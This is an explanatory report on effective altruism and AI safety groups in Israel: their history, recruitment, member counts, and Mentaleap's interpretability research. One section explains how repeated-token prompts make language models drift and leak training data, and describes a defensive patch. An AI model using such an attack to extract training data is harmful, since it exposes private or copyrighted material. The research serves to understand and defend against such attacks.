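# Effective altruism and AI safety community-building in Israel

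## What are effective altruism and AI safety, and which Israeli groups pursue them?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. In Israel, a few small groups promote one or both. The main ones are EA Israel, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research group called Mentaleap, and a Tel Aviv meetup for readers of the web forum LessWrong. Much of their work is community-building, which means recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on a cause. Most public information about these groups comes from progress reports and funding appeals that their leaders wrote.

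### Why many effective altruists give AI priority

Effective altruism is both a field of research into which problems are most urgent and which solutions work best, and a community of people who act on the answers with their money or careers. It started with charity, where advocates hold that some organizations do 100 or even 1,000 times as much good as others for the same money, so the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift. They apply the same reasoning to whole fields of work, usually asking how much is at stake, how few people are already working on the problem, and whether extra effort would help.

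Effective altruists rank AI very high on the first question. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* gives the usual reasoning, which is that machines might outperform people at many or all tasks within a few decades. This could bring enormous benefits, but it could also lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Effective altruists call such dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would also deprive later generations of whatever they might have had, so for anyone who gives those generations much weight, even a modest probability of it can outweigh most other causes.

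The second question is how neglected the problem is. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, counted only about 300 people working directly on the problem. A reader asked how the figure could be so low when AI had been at the top of the movement's agenda for most of a decade. The reply was that the count was strict, excluding people still training for the field and 80,000 Hours' own staff. A looser definition would have given a larger number, but only a very loose one would make the field look crowded. The third question, whether more people would reduce the danger, is the hardest, and answering the other two does not settle it.

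The computer scientist Timnit Gebru thinks this reasoning has done damage. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement had gained "alarming levels of influence" and was steering AI research into a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She traced this to many effective altruists' belief that the world's most pressing problem is an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-like abilities. Someone who takes that risk seriously could still agree with her that people who worry about powerful AI have helped to speed it up.

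Effective altruists have continued to prioritize AI safety despite the criticism. In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* described a revived student club at the University of Pennsylvania as part of a generation of effective altruists "determined to rescue humanity from artificial intelligence".

AI safety covers several kinds of work, and different Israeli groups do different kinds. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers look for mathematical guarantees, while others do interpretability research, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. AI safety also includes policy, technical standards and AI security, which is the protection of models and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse. For an engineer, AI security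 can be close to an ordinary security job.

Israel's many engineers make it an obvious place to recruit if the shortage is of people. EA Israel makes this case in a 2026 funding request, writing that Israel has "an exceptional concentration of talent in AI, biotech, and cybersecurity" but that too little of it is directed at the world's most pressing problems.

### The LessWrong meetup

Israelis were lecturing on AI risk before any of the present groups formed. Joshua Fox gave talks around 2010 to 2012, when the subject was, in his words, "a weird idea at the fringe of ideaspace" (Fox, 2016, *Talk on AI X-risk at Generalist Engineer*). He wanted to make the idea socially acceptable, and he stopped once acceptance began to grow worldwide. In April 2016 he told the LessWrong Tel Aviv mailing list that he would try again, this time speaking to the leading technical people of the city's startups,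 because he could now point to authorities and the ideas were "almost mainstream".

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, in 2009. The Israeli group's regular meetings began in "2013 or so", according to its LessWrong page. *Israel LW meetup* (2013), the announcement of a July meeting that year, credits Gal Hochberg and a visitor from the Center for Applied Rationality, a US nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, with "catalyzing the reboot of LW Israel" six weeks before, so there must have been an earlier group. The July meeting took place in a company's offices in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv.

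The group soon moved to Google's offices in Tel Aviv's Electra Tower. *Israel Less Wrong Meetup* announces an evening there on Thursday 7 August, a date that fits 2014, with games and further discussion of a mailing-list topic, "friendly AI", an older term for AI alignment. By the following spring, according to *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2015), members were meeting every two weeks, alternating lectures with social nights. That notice lists two contacts by first name only, one of whom, Joshua, may be Fox.

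The meetup is a social and discussion group, with no sign of paid staff or legal registration. It shares its audience with the blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. In autumn 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* listed gatherings in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem and Rehovot. The group describes itself on its page as meeting "recently, almost weekly", but the page is undated, so it is uncertain how active the group was in 2026.

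### EA Israel

EA Israel has the broadest purpose of the four. It aims to help Israelis who want to do more good through their careers, projects or donations find the people and resources they need. Its causes include AI safety, global health, animal welfare and biosecurity, and some of its largest projects concern ordinary Israeli charities.

Israel's effective altruism community became active in the last quarter of 2018, according to a reader's comment on Gidon and Sella's *EA Israel Strategy 2020-21*. This fits with EA Israel (2021), which reported registering as a nonprofit in the third quarter of 2020, "two years after the foundation of the Israeli community". Volunteers did most of the work until mid-2021, when EA Israel began turning into a funded organisation with paid staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, helped pay for EA Israel's first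 chief executive, Gidi Kadosh.

EA Israel (2023) reported that it began 2022 with two part-time employees and ended the year with a team of seven. It obtained tax-exempt status near the end of the year. But it also reported that turnover among the new staff was high, the share of highly involved volunteers fell, and some volunteer-led projects did not continue after the change. Kadosh left in October 2022, and Ezra Hausdorff replaced him.

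The team has since shrunk. In 2026 EA Israel reported having the equivalent of 2.3 full-time employees, with nearly all of its funding coming from one Centre for Effective Altruism grant programme. In January 2026 the group held its first national conference, the Impact Summit, which drew 220 people.

### ALTER

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk and policy, began setting up ALTER in 2021 and announced its launch in 2022. Its stated purpose was to build "an academic and policy focus in Israel" on preventing catastrophic and existential risks. ALTER is an *amutah*, an Israeli registered nonprofit association, and Manheim complained at the time of a "byzantine mess of regulations" between registering and being able to operate. ALTER and the Center for Humanities and AI's *AI Safety Israel Conference* (2022) has a page on the website of the Technion, a technical university in Haifa,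 that lists Manheim as ALTER's director.

*Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, an entry on the movement's online EA Forum, classes ALTER as an academic research and advocacy body, which describes it better than "community group". ALTER's plans for 2023 included building "a community of people in Israel working on AI safety", but by the end of 2024 it was calling its policy work almost exclusively international and only its talent development mainly Israeli. It had a motive to describe its work this way, since a reviewer for one funder had just objected that Israel was not a priority country, but its later activities support the description. ALTER (2026) reported work mainly on AI policy, and within that on international standards for matters such as human oversight of AI systems. It also does some biosecurity work and runs a long campaign to have Israel add iodine to table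 salt.

ALTER has also hosted Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose learning-theoretic agenda aims to base alignment on mathematical theorems about learning agents. In mid-2026, ALTER reported that her research team, CoRAL, was now "substantively separate", though her salary still passed through ALTER, which also gave the team some administrative help. ALTER had tentative funding to the end of 2028.

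### Mentaleap

Itay Yona, a security and machine-learning researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, started Mentaleap in 2022. It was a reading and hackathon group for EA Israel members who wanted to reduce the risk from AI through interpretability research, or reverse-engineering neural networks. It has the narrowest subject of the four groups. According to EA Israel, it had seven permanent members at the end of its first year.

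By 2025 Yona was seeking funding for a collective of more than 500 people. Yona's appeal, *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability*, does not use the name Mentaleap, but the founder, subject and three-year history match. The 500 cannot be compared with the seven permanent members of 2022 to show how fast the active core grew, because the two figures measure different things. Yona wanted some of the money to "establish a legal and organizational foundation", which implies that the group still had no legal entity after three years. It is unclear whether the group has registered since then. Its previous grant was due to run out at the end of August 2025.

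### Shared people and a shared office

The Israeli scene is smaller than its four group names suggest, because the groups share people. At the end of 2023 ALTER had eight people on its board: Yonatan Cale, Shahar Avin, Vanessa Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich and Ezra Hausdorff. At least five of them had a clear tie to one of the other groups. Hausdorff was running EA Israel, and Kadosh had run it before him. Early that year, EA Israel listed Kadosh and Arad among the four members of its own board. Fox came from the LessWrong circle. Kosoy had given a beginners' talk on existential risk from AI, which *Asaf Ifergan's Shortform* announced as a joint event of EA Israel and LessWrong Israel.

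Manheim hosted the Rehovot gathering in the 2022 round of rationalist meetups and gave his ALTER address as the contact. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Israel* page lists a post by Manheim, Kadosh, Arad and four others. Yona is not listed on ALTER's board, but he recruited Mentaleap's first participants from EA Israel's membership.

These groups have also shared space. The LessWrong group's page mentions a growing EA group meeting in the same building. When ALTER launched, Manheim planned to share EA Israel's office, where one ALTER employee already worked and he came in once a week. In 2022, EA Israel moved to an office that was also a co-working space, and people interested in AI safety later held regular group working days there. The war that began in October 2023 interrupted those days, and at the end of 2024 ALTER reported only "discussion of restarting" them.

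Some of this closeness was deliberate. In its strategy for 2020–21, EA Israel proposed to incubate projects, which would "graduate" into separate organisations once they were large enough. Probably Good, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, seems to be an early example. EA Israel reported in 2021 that it had supported the founding of an unnamed career-guidance organisation, and its next annual report lists Probably Good among the organisations it helps. VIVID, the startup that Kadosh left to lead, builds tools for self-improvement. Neither is an AI safety organisation. By EA Israel's count, the community had launched six organisations in two years.

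The overlap limits how far one group's report can corroborate another's. EA Israel listed ALTER's iodine campaign, Kosoy's research, VIVID and Mentaleap among the Israeli community's achievements for 2022, so adding up the results in the separate reports would count some of them twice. EA Israel's chief executive was also on ALTER's board when ALTER called the co-working day at EA Israel's office "successful".

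### Has anyone started a new group since 2025?

Public sources mention no university AI safety club, Hebrew-language AI safety course or other AI safety community group started in Israel in 2025 or 2026. EA Israel helped to start student groups at Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University in 2022, but these deal with effective altruism and career choice in general. The lack of public records is weaker evidence about informal groups than about registered ones, because a small student club organised on WhatsApp could easily go unnoticed.

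PauseAI, an international campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, does not seem to have an Israeli branch either. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, lists 16 national chapters in 2026, and Israel is not among them. Starting one would require few resources, since PauseAI offers small grants and campaign materials and says most national groups run on volunteers. It also advises founders to recruit from existing EA and AI safety groups, which Israel has.

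Most additions since 2025 have been events and programmes from established organisations. The AI Security Forum, a conference for specialists, met in Tel Aviv in 2025 with speakers from Meta, the Technion and the research institute RAND. ALTER (2025) announced an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel. In 2026 EA Israel was preparing its newest fellowship, on biosecurity, with a student biotechnology network. The closest thing to a new AI programme based in Israel is a 12-week incubator for AI security projects from Coefficient Giving, the large US grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the incubator in May 2026, with Tel Aviv as one of four cities where participants could work.

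## How does EA Israel recruit members, and how many work on AI?

EA Israel attracts people with public events and short courses, then tries to move the most interested into volunteering and eventually into careers that do more good. At the end of 2022 it counted about 100 highly engaged members. It did not report how many worked on AI safety, but its list of members' achievements suggests that roughly ten had some regular involvement and very few did it for a living.

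### From a first event to a new career

Recruits typically first meet the group at a talk. EA Israel (2023) reported around 20 public events in 2022, on subjects such as careers, entrepreneurship and individual causes, with about 500 participants, or about 25 per event. The total probably counts some regulars several times. Anyone who wants more can fill in a form on the website, and EA Israel then arranges a one-to-one call. The call is mainly meant to find the newcomer something to do, which the group has found to be one of the best ways to get people involved.

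Students can also join through their universities. EA Israel set up an elective course in practical ethics at Tel Aviv University and reported in 2021 that forty students had enrolled in its first semester. The student groups at Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University run a year-long introductory fellowship. Fellows study theory in the first semester and set up their own projects in the second. In 2022 the two groups had a total of 25 fellows, who were launching about ten projects, and reached about 120 other students through workshops and events.

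They focus mainly on choosing a career, which suits Israeli students. Most Israelis start university at 21 or older, after compulsory military service. A commenter on EA Israel's strategy pointed out that this makes them more career-minded than students elsewhere and leaves them less time for clubs.

EA Israel offers a "crash course" for people with jobs. Its *Recommended activity for local groups* describes the original version, which had four sessions, two weeks apart. The first three asked why one should do "the most" good, what "good" means, and how to use evidence and reason to find the answer. Only the fourth introduced the leading causes and how to choose between them, so a newcomer could easily finish the course having spent less than an hour on AI.

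The organisers did not advertise the first two courses. They invited people from earlier events whom they had marked in their database as high-potential. They hoped that ten people would start each course, seven would finish and three would become active contributors. Afterwards they reported that at least four in seven had become highly involved because of the course. One participant became a community manager at EA Israel. Others applied to a charity incubator, tried to found a startup, or planned to "earn to give" (take a well-paid job in order to donate). The organisers listed no outcomes in AI safety.

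Four in seven participants became active, but some of them would probably have done so without the course, because the organisers had picked people they already expected to get involved. There was no comparison group to show how many. The rate is still high for a course that cost up to $30 a meeting, mostly for biscuits and coffee. In 2022 EA Israel ran nine crash courses with 59 graduates, an average of between six and seven per course, but did not say how many of them went on to do anything further.

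Graduates who stay can join a volunteer project or ask for career advice from members with relevant experience and a little training. They can also submit a CV to be matched with jobs at effective altruist organisations, or get help with a grant application. The last step is usually a trip abroad to one of the movement's international conferences. EA Israel encourages members to apply and helps them prepare, and 48 went in 2022. It expected far fewer to go in 2023 because the Centre for Effective Altruism was going to stop paying for travel.

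### Growth as a means to an end

This route grew out of early disappointments. In their 2020 strategy, Gidon and Sella wrote that most events drew about a hundred people and that three to six people a month asked to become more involved, but that most of them never followed through. Some did not find the ideas appealing. Some had the wrong impression of the group, such as that it was only for people in quantitative professions. Others liked the ideas but could not commit the time. The leaders decided to spend little effort on the unpersuaded, correct the wrong impressions with better branding, and offer busy people structured courses and clearly defined tasks. They also cut back on outreach because they had too few experienced members to look after the newcomers they already had.

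At first EA Israel focused on building the community and avoided running its own charitable projects. Newcomers complained that it was "only talking". Gidon and Sella attributed this to a *tachles* attitude, an Israeli preference for getting down to business, and began to offer projects. They judged projects partly by what they did for volunteers, so one that taught useful skills or eased someone into the movement could be worth running even if its direct benefits were modest.

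The strategy's main goal was to maximise the community's long-term impact, and increasing membership was one way to do that. EA Israel repeated the point in its report on 2022, calling growth "a means to an end" and saying it wanted an "outward-facing" community. *EAG London 22*, EA Israel's summary of a conference talk, describes newcomers as "users" with a concrete problem and the group as their "service provider".

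By then EA Israel had shifted its emphasis towards new organisations. In its 2020 strategy, it had aimed to help found at least two by 2024. After the community launched six, EA Israel concluded that enabling independent projects was the most valuable thing it did. That conclusion is reasonable, but the number of launches provides little evidence of how much good the organisations did, or whether their founders would have started them without EA Israel.

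### What the community survey found

The best evidence on who these members are comes from a survey that EA Israel ran in late 2020 and published the next year. It had a short questionnaire for anybody who followed the group, which got 73 responses, and a detailed one for active members, which got 13. The group had between 1,300 and 2,100 followers across its channels, so only about 4% to 6% of them answered, and EA Israel warned of "a clear self-selection bias".

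Most respondents said that effective altruism had affected their career choices, and a third said the effect was significant. Of those with a significant income, 62% gave regularly to charities they considered effective, though usually only a small percentage of their earnings. About half had first heard of effective altruism through EA Israel. This suggests that the group was reaching people the international movement had missed, but a high figure is to be expected because the questionnaire went to EA Israel's own followers.

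The respondents were mostly in their twenties, and most studied or worked in science or technology, which is the right background for technical AI safety work. Men outnumbered women by three to two, and the vast majority of respondents lived in central Israel, where fewer than half of Israelis live. All were Jewish, though about a fifth of Israel's population is Arab. Two-thirds wanted lectures on specific subjects, and half wanted to hear about career opportunities. Some wanted to take part "with less totality", which sounds like a complaint that the movement is too demanding.

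The survey results do not show which causes members favoured. When a reader from the Philippine group asked why, the team replied that it had left the question out of the short questionnaire to save space. It had asked the 13 active members, but decided that their answers alone offered no "actionable insight" and did not publish them. It promised to reconsider for the next survey. The EA Forum page on EA Israel lists no later survey.

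### How many members worked on AI?

Without a survey, the nearest thing to a count is the appendix to EA Israel's report on 2022, in which members described what they had done that year. It covers 15 people by name. Five mention AI safety work of some kind:

- Vanessa Kosoy did alignment research as her main occupation.
- Itay Yona ran Mentaleap.
- Yovel Rom, a machine-learning researcher at a medical company, took an alignment course and worked with Yona on replicating an interpretability result.
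- Shay Ben Moshe was considering a move into technical AI safety.
- Ido Gedanken, who had joined a venture capital firm, studied whether one could invest in AI safety startups.

Edo Arad also reported, with a smiley, having "almost solved AI safety". The other entries include work on iodine deficiency, disease, meat substitutes and farming in Zambia.

The high share of five in 15 is unreliable because people who reply to a request for achievements are not a fair sample of the membership. A better estimate starts from the seven permanent members of Mentaleap, who met every two or three weeks. Adding Kosoy, Ben Moshe, Gedanken and ALTER's David Manheim brings the total to 11, or 12 if Rom was not one of the seven. If all of them were among the 100 highly engaged members, about one in nine of those members was involved in AI safety. Most of that involvement was spare-time study or a career plan.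 Only Kosoy and Manheim clearly had related paid work, and the appendix mentions Manheim only for his iodine project.

The figure of 100 is uncertain because EA Israel did not define "highly engaged" in its report. EA Estonia used the term for people who had spent more than 100 hours on effective altruist material, made career plans and taken significant steps towards doing good. It counted 23 to 30 of them in a population of 1.3 million. Israel has about seven times as many people, so if the two groups meant the same thing, Estonia had roughly twice as many highly engaged members per head. A group of 100 was a small base for recruiting AI researchers in a country with as many engineers as Israel.

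### Maximum Impact and the other causes

Charity evaluation competed most with AI safety for members' time. The Maximum Impact programme helped Israeli charities measure how much good they did for the money they spent. More than 160 charities applied to the ten-month pilot. EA Israel chose 25, and 21 published an analysis, at an average cost of $6,300 each, according to EA Israel's *Local charity evaluation*. Two of the seven staff members built the programme, and 15 to 20 community volunteers worked on it, which is more people than the total estimated to work on AI safety.

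Gidon and Sella had found that many Israelis liked effective altruism's principles but wanted to help other Israelis first. The Maximum Impact programme responded by comparing local charities, so it could start from that preference and later suggest giving abroad.

The judges gave prizes to three charities. One runs water and sanitation projects in Ethiopia, and another helps migrant workers recover unpaid wages. The third, Smoke-Free Israel, campaigns for tobacco taxes, and EA Israel thought it might be more cost-effective than the international charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The estimate was 7.18 years of healthy life per dollar, or about 14 cents per healthy year, which is hard to believe. A reader asked whether the tax reform might have happened a little later anyway. Arad, who had reviewed the analysis, agreed that it had not allowed for this and thought that doing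 so could cut the estimate by a factor of three to ten.

EA Israel also admitted that the programme had moved little money, with only $10,000 going to the leading charities in the first month of its donation website. The programme did better at recruiting people. Ten young academics joined the community to do the research, and more than 80 people came to a related hackathon that EA Israel held with the Tel Aviv University group.

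Other members worked on animal welfare and global health. Before Maximum Impact, volunteers analysed an Israeli charity's programme to promote vegan diets and raised money for the Good Food Institute, which supports alternatives to meat. EA Israel planned new sub-groups for 2023 in animal welfare, global health, biosecurity, and democracy and technology. AI safety already had a volunteer-run group and the co-working days.

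### Should the group recruit directly for AI safety?

EA Israel deliberately covered a range of causes. Gidon and Sella did not want newcomers to think effective altruism was only about AI risk or any other single cause. They worried that even a run of Facebook posts on one subject could give a visitor the wrong idea in the minute or two before losing interest. They tried to balance the topics and to present AI safety events as being about one of several causes.

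This has sometimes helped AI safety too. Yona found Mentaleap's first members in EA Israel. Ben Moshe wanted to found an organisation, and turned to AI only when no other idea excited him. One participant in the charity evaluation hackathon later joined the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, an international research organisation. This is the clearest case in EA Israel's reports of a participant taking a paid AI safety job. A group that talked only about AI might never have met these people, although the hackathon participant could already have been interested in AI policy.

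A broad community produces few career changes of any kind. For its next national conference, EA Israel hopes for at least 200 attendees, with at least 20 of them entering its advising and fellowship programmes. It expects that within a year one or two people will have taken a new job, founded an organisation or started a degree in a priority field, with the conference as a meaningful cause. The conference covers five such fields, so if AI safety attracted a fifth of the career changes, it would gain one person every two and a half to five years. The organisers want to emphasise AI safety and biosecurity, so the real share could be higher, but the number would still be very small.

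Recruiting broadly can also mislead the people it attracts. Ezra Hausdorff, who posts on the EA Forum as ezrah, observed that some people join because of global health or animal welfare "but then discover that at EAG everyone is only talking about AI". EAG (EA Global) is one of the conferences EA Israel sends members to. Someone who joined to help animals may reasonably feel cheated there. An engineer who came for AI safety would not be surprised, and would not have had to attend three sessions on the meaning of doing good first.

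Direct recruitment therefore looks like the better choice for anyone whose only aim is to get more people working on AI safety. EA Israel has made some use of it, with a programme for cybersecurity professionals that it advertised in *Program Manager, Heron Program for AI Cybersecurity*. A group can use both approaches, but one with two or three staff has to split their hours between them.

### Paid staff and lost volunteers

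EA Israel's move to paid staff brought both growth and disruption. The number of active volunteers rose from about 35 in spring 2021 to about 80 at the end of 2022, though the most committed members became a smaller share of the community. A monthly online discussion group got good reviews but stopped when the staff changed. Two members founded a community for technology entrepreneurs, which grew to about 100 participants before it stalled.

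EA Israel said staff turnover had slowed its growth, and planned to hire two or three more people in early 2023 with a "high bar for expected continuity". It did not explain why the volunteers gradually left. Volunteers may do less once others are paid for the same work, or their projects may depend on a relationship with a particular organiser and end when that organiser leaves.

Some of the turnover resulted from the group's strategy. In 2020, Gidon and Sella listed leaders leaving for their own projects among the group's most serious risks. In 2022, EA Israel regarded new projects as its best work, and it lost Kadosh to one of them, VIVID.

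### The 2023 targets and what followed

EA Israel set ambitious goals for 2023 but published no annual report for that year on the EA Forum. As of April 2025, its latest post listed there was the report on 2022. Most of the 2023 targets therefore have no public results.

| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged members | About 100 | 150 | No published count |
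| University groups | 2 | 5 | No published count |
| People in university intro fellowships | 25 fellows | 45 graduates | No published count |
| Crash-course graduates | 59 | 100 | No published count |
| Career changes due to EA Israel | No figure | At least 20 a year | No published count |
| Money raised for effective charities | No figure | 500,000 shekels (about $135,000) | $10,000 in the first month |
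| Staff | Team of 7 | 6 full-time equivalents | 2.3 full-time equivalents in 2026 |

The group had also hoped to hold an international-style conference in spring 2024, but it did not hold its first national one until January 2026. The war would have upset any plan for that winter and spring. Interest in effective altruism was also falling elsewhere. *Building sustainable momentum*, by Zach and Oscar, the chief executive and chief of staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that engagement with the centre's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025. EA Israel's staff shrank by much more than a moderate decline abroad would explain.

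Hausdorff was still running EA Israel at the end of 2023. In an undated advertisement, *Co Director*, EA Israel sought someone to share the leadership and design "career-focused programs". It is unclear who held either post in 2026. By then the group was offering a career fellowship, one-to-one advice and a job board. The January conference had taken more than two-fifths of the staff's time for four months.

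Half of the 220 people who came were new or fairly new to effective altruism. Only 51 people filled in the feedback form, and about 28 of them (55%) said the event would affect their career path. The funding page for the next conference carries a warm endorsement from Gidon Kadosh, EA Israel's first chief executive, an attendee who changed some career plans as a result.

EA Israel listed what several other attendees did next, and none went into AI safety. A lawyer began working with ALTER on the case for regulating synthetic biology. Another attendee volunteered to help predict where disease-carrying mosquitoes will spread. A computer science engineer switched to sustainable development and got a place on a master's course.

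## What do the AI safety reading groups and courses do?

Israel's AI safety groups discuss research papers, enter weekend research competitions and run an introductory course. Before the war began in October 2023, people interested in the subject also worked side by side each week in EA Israel's office. Mentaleap's meetings have produced the most, including a paper by its founder that explains a strange failure in language models. The organisers have published few attendance figures and no count of people who went on to work in AI safety.

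### How Mentaleap works

In its first year, Mentaleap met every two or three weeks to discuss papers and take part in online hackathons, short competitions in which teams try out research ideas. EA Israel described the participants as information security specialists, AI researchers and neuroscientists. Security specialists have relevant experience because many of them already work out how complicated, undocumented systems function.

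Yona is one of them. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in December 2022, contains notes from a call with Yona about working out what a program does without its source code. Beginners waste a lot of time trying to follow every instruction. Experts run the program on many inputs, guess how it works, and test the guess by looking for an unusual pattern. For example, if a block of code does a lot of floating-point multiplication and the code that handles images calls it, it is probably decompressing an image. Experts study the details only after this step. The comparison with neural networks is limited because ordinary software stores its inputs in standard formats, while much of the work of understanding a network is finding out how it represents anything.

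A month before those notes appeared, Yona helped organise a local site for a weekend hackathon on interpretability. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries, including one from an "israel xai team" (XAI means explainable AI). That team was probably Mentaleap's, though it did not use the name. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* describes a project that examined an AI player of Connect Four. This seems to be the Israeli entry, since that entry's title refers to "solved games". Mathematicians know the best move in every Connect Four position, so researchers can compare what happens inside the network with the right answer. The project was only a pilot.

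By 2025 the group had added mentored research. Dan Barzilay led the mentoring, and Yanir Marmor helped with logistics and partnerships. Members took online courses together and held regular meetings where they could get technical help with their projects. According to Yona, the group also used part of a $40,000 grant to fly ten participants to major conferences.

### Seven members or 500?

In 2022, Mentaleap had seven permanent members, presumably the people who came to most meetings, and more than 40 participants, who had taken part at some point. The participant count is the most comparable earlier figure to the 500 or more members that Yona claimed in 2025, but even this comparison probably exaggerates the growth. Yona did not say who counted as a member, and the 500 may include everyone who ever joined a mailing list or chat group, where people often stay for years after they lose interest.

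Still, 500 is five times the number of highly engaged members EA Israel had at the end of 2022. Unless EA Israel grew enormously after that, most of Mentaleap's 500 had at most a loose connection to effective altruism. That would be an achievement for a group that started among EA Israel's members, because it would mean that interpretability attracts people who might not be drawn to a talk on doing good.

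Yona also counted more than 40 reading sessions in three years, about one every four weeks. At the 2022 pace, there would have been 50 to 80. The war may explain the difference, or Yona may not have counted hackathons and research meetings. Typical attendance would be a much better measure of the group's size than either membership figure, but Yona did not report it.

### Why language models fail to repeat a word

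A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user asks a model to repeat a word over and over, some models comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that this request could also make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, which is a security problem.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the drift to "attention sinks". At each layer of a model, every token takes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights must add up to one, even when the other tokens hold nothing useful. In that case, models learn to put most of the weight on the first token, which contributes little to the average. That token is the attention sink, and earlier research found that models need it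 to write fluently.

To use the first token in this way, the model has to distinguish it from other tokens. In LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, the first layer does this indirectly. Its attention goes mostly to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the result is recognisably different from that of an ordinary token. This difference causes one or two neurons in the next layer to add very large values to the first token's internal representation, which then draw attention in the later layers.

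A long run of one word fools this mechanism. Suppose that $k$ other tokens come first, followed by $n$ copies of a word with content $v$. When the last copy takes its weighted average, every copy contributes $v$, so only the $k$ earlier tokens can pull the result away from $v$. As the text gets longer, each token's share of the weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The total pull is therefore at most

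$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the largest content vector and $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model. As $n$ grows, this limit falls towards zero, and the last copy looks more and more like a word standing alone at the start of a text. The model then treats the copies as extra first tokens, gives them far too much attention, and loses track of the task. The copies have identical content despite their different positions because these models use position only to set the weights.

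The proof concerns what happens in the limit. In tests, LLaMA-1 needed about 450 repetitions, LLaMA-2 1,000, Mistral 1,200 and LLaMA-3 4,000. All four were small versions with seven or eight billion parameters.

To test whether the suspect neurons caused the effect, researchers gave LLaMA-2 1,200 repetitions of the word pieces in "Another one bites the dust" and set the neurons' output to zero. The large values shrank for both the repeated words and the true first token, which is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But a few words, including "Another" and "dust", did not create sinks however often they appeared, so something else must matter too.

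The authors then wrote a small patch that holds the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. They reported that it stopped the drift, and they checked for side effects on five standard tests. LLaMA-2's scores moved by less than one percentage point in either direction. Mistral's fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness. The authors called the changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's consistent drop suggests that the patch makes it perform slightly worse.

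The paper shows that blocking requests that repeat a word, a simpler defence, would not be enough, because certain sequences of different words also create sinks. It does not measure how often an attacker could exploit this.

The paper explains the drift much better than the leaks. When the researchers gave Pythia, a model whose training data is public, 50 repetitions of "as", it wrote a passage on 3D printing that resembled a website in the data. The passage is so generic that the model could have produced it without memorising the page. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know how attention sinks lead to leaks.

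The research closely follows the approach that Yona had described to Nanda. It starts with strange behaviour, finds an unusual pattern (the very large values), and works back to the few neurons responsible. It shows that interpretability can diagnose a particular flaw and suggest a repair. The paper does not address the much harder question of whether the same methods could reveal that a model has dangerous goals.

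Yona and colleagues published the paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It is unclear how much credit Mentaleap deserves. Yona presented the paper as a product of the community, by two of its members, but the five authors listed their affiliations as Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, and did not mention Mentaleap. Three of them, including Yona, were at DeepMind, so they might well have written it without a reading group in Israel.

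### The members' other papers

Mentaleap has a stronger claim to *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025), a preprint by two independent researchers. *Superscopes* improves on Patchscopes, a technique for translating a model's internal activity into words. Patchscopes copies a piece of that activity into a new prompt, for example in place of X in "The meaning of X is", and the model completes the sentence. The answer is often sensible, but for the output of some components it is almost always nonsense. Jacobi and Niv suspected that the signal from these components was too weak, so they multiplied it before copying it.

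Their examples are striking. For the last piece of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", a multiplier of three gave "Chemical Compound", nine gave "Rock band" and twelve gave "Band from California". Their broader comparison with Patchscopes is less convincing. They tried at least six multipliers, including 1, which is the same as using Patchscopes. If they counted the best result each time, as their software does, their method could not have scored worse than Patchscopes, and the extra attempts gave it more chances of a lucky match. They counted an answer as correct if an automatic similarity score passed 0.3, a threshold they chose from their own observations.

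Yona also listed a paper by Amir Sarid, then under review, on "early exit" in reasoning models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as cutting off a model's reasoning before its natural end to reduce the cost of running it. Sarid's paper does not seem to be public under the title Yona gave. Early exit mainly improves efficiency, so the paper's inclusion suggests that the group interprets its subject broadly. Yona mentioned three more papers in progress with Israeli professors on "core challenges in AI safety", but did not name the professors or the topics.

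The acknowledgements are some independent evidence of a research network. Jacobi and Niv thanked Yona's co-author Yossi Gandelsman for feedback, and Guy Dar, who had worked on a forerunner of the Superscopes technique, is thanked in both papers.

### The introductory course and the co-working day

Mentaleap's papers are difficult for newcomers to the field. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an international course in which small groups discuss set readings, is easier to start with. ALTER (2023) reported that it had helped to start one round in Israel and would run a second that year. It did not say how many people enrolled or finished. ALTER did not mention the course in its next update, at the end of 2023, so it is unclear whether the second round took place.

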